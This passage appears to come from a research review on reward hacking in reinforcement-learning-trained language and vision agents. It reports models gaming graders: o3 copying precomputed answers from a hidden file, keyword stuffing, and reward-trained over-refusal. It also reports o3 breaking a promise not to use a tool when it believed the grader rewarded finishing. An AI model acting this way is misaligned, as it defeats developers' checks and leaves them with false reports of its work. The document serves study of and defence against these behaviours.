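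Now suppose the designer adds a penalty that lowers the proxy's value for the sky crop to 0.3, when the designer's own value for it is 0.4. An agent that makes the good crop 35% of the time and otherwise gives no answer scores 0.35 under both the proxy and the designer's values. This agent scores higher than one that crops the sky under the proxy, but lower under the designer's values. Only a penalty that brings the proxy's value to exactly 0.4 rules out every such disagreement, and the proxy must match the designer's value for every other behaviour too. A list of penalties therefore makes a reward unhackable only if the resulting reward is a complete statement of what the designer wants.

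The theorem doesn't measure how much harm the remaining gaps do. The penalty in the example halves the disagreement, and training may never reach the policies that are still ranked wrongly. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They also show that useful unhackable proxies exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates with a corrected technical condition. One of their practical conclusions is that designers should limit what the agent can do, instead of relying on the reward alone.

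### Refusals and keyword stuffing

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a vision-language model's reward in stages and measured hacking at each stage. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. The models gave a single response and had no tools.

The first reward checks only whether the response contains a refusal phrase. Refusing a risky request earns +3 and answering it −3, while refusing a harmless one earns −1.5 and answering it +1.5. A model therefore gets a higher expected reward by refusing whenever it puts the chance of risk above one third. Yao and colleagues call this reward "outcome-only", but it never checks whether an answer is correct, so their results for it are weak evidence about the outcome rewards used to train cropping agents.

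The second reward adds credit for words that appear in a reference answer. The third adds a bonus for naming objects in the image and a penalty for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of those objects. A much larger model not used in this training then judged what share of responses were hacks, such as needless refusals.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
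| With reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With object bonus and penalty | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, and the second reward reduced hacking at every model size. Adding requests with an unclear level of risk raised hacking rates, and the smallest model's rate reached 48.1% under the first reward.

Yao and colleagues also checked how common hacks were among only the responses that earned more reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same request. They did this to separate hacking that the reward encourages from random scoring errors and faults the model already had. If the reward's errors were random, hacks would be about as common in this group as overall. In several settings they were more common, for both the smallest and largest models.

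This measure, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, doesn't account for whether the fine-tuned model had already hacked the same request, so a high rate alone can't prove that training created the failure. Comparing responses from before and after training is more convincing. After training with the first reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses as worse than before. With the second reward, that fell to 26.4%, and average quality rose.

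The third reward is the closest this study comes to testing a penalty, and it made hacking slightly more common at every size, by about 7 to 11 responses on 320 test requests. The formula may explain why. Suppose a response has ten content words, four of them unsupported, and the image has 19 listed objects. Naming five of those objects adds a bonus of 0.38 and lowers the penalty from 0.64 to 0.43, because the penalty depends on the share of unsupported words. After a small deduction for length, the model gains about 0.55 without correcting any of its four mistakes.

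Yao and colleagues describe this keyword stuffing as a new shortcut, but they don't count hacks by type. They added the bonus and the penalty at the same time, so it's unclear which one did the harm. The total hacking rate stayed well below the rate under the first reward, so the two changes together removed more hacking than they displaced.

On a different task, answering questions about charts, Yao and colleagues extended the second reward with a judge model's verdict on whether the image supports the response. Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. In that run, the same model later counted the hacks, which may make the result look better than it is.

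### Closing loopholes in the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether closing loopholes in the environment reduces hacking. The benchmark gives text agents a command line, Python, files and four kinds of work: processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged datasets. Each kind has six steps, and every task can be solved without hacking.

In one task, the agent has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file with the precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. The benchmark marked the answer correct and separately recorded an exploit.

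DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. V3 was then trained mainly on examples, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of work. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not as proof that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap.

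The smallest rates warrant some caution. V3's rate on data processing is 0.4%, but the paper describes ten instances of each kind of work. Even if each instance supplied six scored steps, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, which is higher than the one reported. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between the two models.

Thaman then tried four changes to the environment, one at a time and together:

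| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Removing access to unneeded files | 4.1% |
| Protected grader and strict output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Each change on its own removed between a fifth and two fifths of the exploits. It would have removed almost none if agents always switched to another loophole when one closed. If the four changes worked independently, together they would leave an exploit rate of about 1.3%. The measured rate was 0.8%, so there is no sign that they undermine each other.

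But these models had finished training before they were tested, and none of them trained in the protected environment. During training, an agent makes thousands of attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens any new exploit that works. Thaman expects designers to need new protections as models improve.

Exploits also became more common when solving the task honestly took more work. On harder versions of the tasks with the same loopholes, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%, respectively. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a penalty or protection will work on difficult ones.

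### Penalties that can't add reward

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties to protect another part of the reward. It trains text agents to repair software and complete command-line tasks. Each attempt earns an outcome reward $\alpha$, and each stage of the work, such as reproducing the bug, earns a score $\beta$. Both are either +1 or −1. A judge model decides part of $\beta$, and an agent can mislead it by repeatedly running the same test to look thorough.

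A program therefore gives every step a third score, $\gamma$, which is −1 for an empty action and 0 otherwise (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the discount factor). Six rules define empty actions:

- running the same command three times in a row
- running a command that does nothing
- printing fixed text
- running a script that only prints
- taking no action in a step before the last one
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed

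Before checking for empty actions, the reward for a step is

$$r=\alpha+w\beta,\qquad w=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if } \alpha=1\\ 0.2 & \text{if } \alpha=-1\end{cases}$$

If $\gamma=-1$, the step's reward is the lower of $r$ and −1. The reward for an empty action in a good stage of a successful attempt therefore drops from 1.5 to −1. In a failed stage of a failed attempt, $r$ is already −1.2, so the penalty has no effect. The stage scores and penalties apply only when either none of the attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. Other groups use the outcome reward alone.

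An agent can get at most zero from the penalty $\gamma$, and any ordinary step already gets zero. Unlike a tool bonus, the penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to look for low-effort actions that count as tool use. GRPO does give unpenalised steps a relative advantage when other steps in the comparison are penalised, but repeating an action can't increase that advantage.

A penalty-only term can still change behaviour in unwanted ways. The agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. When Helm and Gurevych added a small constant penalty for tool calls, their agent stopped zooming. The rules for empty actions reduce this risk because they penalise steps without an action and don't penalise useful calls. The agent can also change a useless command just enough to avoid the penalty, for example by reading a different irrelevant file each time.

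Wang, Friedland and colleagues tested the penalty by repeating a 30-step training run without it, keeping everything else the same. The agent trained without the penalty solved 49.4% of 500 software problems instead of 56.0%. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty, which almost never repeated commands.

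This is good evidence that the penalty stopped the behaviour it targets. It can't show whether other kinds of hacking increased, because the count uses the same rules as the penalty. The higher score on hidden tests suggests that any displaced hacking did less harm than the penalty prevented.

In a separate check, a stronger model reviewed 5,912 stage scores from training and judged 4.84% of them wrong. The paper doesn't compare that error rate with and without the penalty, which would have been a much better test of whether the penalty moved reward hacking elsewhere.

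### Learning what the grader wants

A penalty can also teach a model about its grader, the program or model that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the behaviour the developer intended, such a model behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intentions.

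To measure how reward-seeking a model is, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the developer's leadership wants honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. The more the behaviour of the two copies differs in the direction of what their graders reward, the more reward-seeking the model is.

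They applied this to versions of o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests combined, though unevenly between tests.

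The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty accounted for nearly all of the difference. A penalty could work very well if such a model expects it, but the result also suggests that the model might return to the old behaviour wherever it expects no penalty.

Højmark and colleagues argue that further training may not remove this tendency, because a model that guesses the grader's rules correctly gets full reward. They didn't train any model with added penalties, so it is unknown whether penalties for specific exploits make reward-seeking more common. They found that training a model to hack makes it more sensitive to the grader. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and for Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15.

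Varied training may also encourage reward-seeking. A habit such as writing placeholder comments earns reward in one kind of task, while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in many. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. Adding new kinds of tasks, a common remedy for narrow shortcuts, may therefore favour reward-seeking, which is a more general shortcut.

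### How far this applies to image agents

The two theorems don't depend on whether the agent sees text or images. The measured rates transfer much less well to tool-using vision-language agents, because Yao and colleagues studied images without tools and none of the other experiments included images. An agent that can only crop images can't copy answers from a hidden file or edit a grader, but one that manipulates images in Python might be able to do both, depending on which files it can reach.

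Vision agents also tend to be smaller and to train for a few hundred steps on similar questions. Under the toy model, these conditions make specific habits more likely than general reward-seeking. The shortcuts seen so far are consistent with this, since each exploits a particular reward.

Rules for empty actions carry over where a program can recognise waste exactly, such as a rotation by zero degrees or a request for the unchanged image. Wasted crops are harder to catch because their coordinates don't show whether the agent needed to look.

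Closing loopholes probably carries over better than adding penalties. Dong and colleagues countered a shortcut by removing upright images from the first training stage, and Helm and Gurevych did so by leaving the text of the call unchanged. Neither had to add a reward term. Penalties have had mixed results. Long and colleagues' agent almost stopped making redundant calls, but S1-VL stopped using tools altogether when penalized for extra calls.

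### Testing for displacement

An adequate test would vary only the reward. For a reward with three penalties, such as CodeVision's, researchers would train with all three, with none, and with each removed in turn.

Removing one penalty at a time can hide an effect when two penalties cover the same behaviour. In CodeVision, both the turn limit and the inappropriate-tool penalty apply to a second rotation of an upright photograph, so removing either one still leaves the rotation penalised. Testing three more rewards, each with a single penalty, would reveal the hidden effect. Researchers would then have eight rewards to test, which requires 24 runs if they repeat each one three times to measure chance variation.

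Researchers have to count hacks independently of the reward. A program could record the number of rotations, the overlap between crops, and whether the agent answered before it called a tool. People could label a sample of the rest without knowing which reward produced each rollout. A judge model could help if it played no part in training. Searching the agent's reasoning for admissions wouldn't be enough, because 28% of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark had no explicit justification, even among models that show their reasoning.

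Researchers could then calculate how much hacking moved:

$$D=\frac{\text{increase in other shortcuts}}{\text{decrease in the penalised shortcut}}$$

Suppose a penalty cuts the share of rollouts that try every rotation from 30% to 5%, while the share that use some other shortcut rises from 10% to 25%. Then $D$ = 15/25 = 0.6, so the increase in other shortcuts offsets three fifths of the decrease. A value near 0 would mean that the penalty stopped the hacking, while a value near 1 would mean that it only changed the form of the hacking. Some shortcuts do more harm than others, so $D$ should be reported with accuracy on questions that require the tool.

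The test also needs exploits that no penalty covers. For an agent that writes Python, researchers could put the correct rotation in the image's file name. If the file name contains the rotation during training, researchers can see whether penalising other shortcuts leads the agent to use this one. In a second version, the file name contains the rotation only after training. If the penalised agent then uses it as often as an agent trained without penalties, the penalties have taught it to avoid only the penalised shortcuts.
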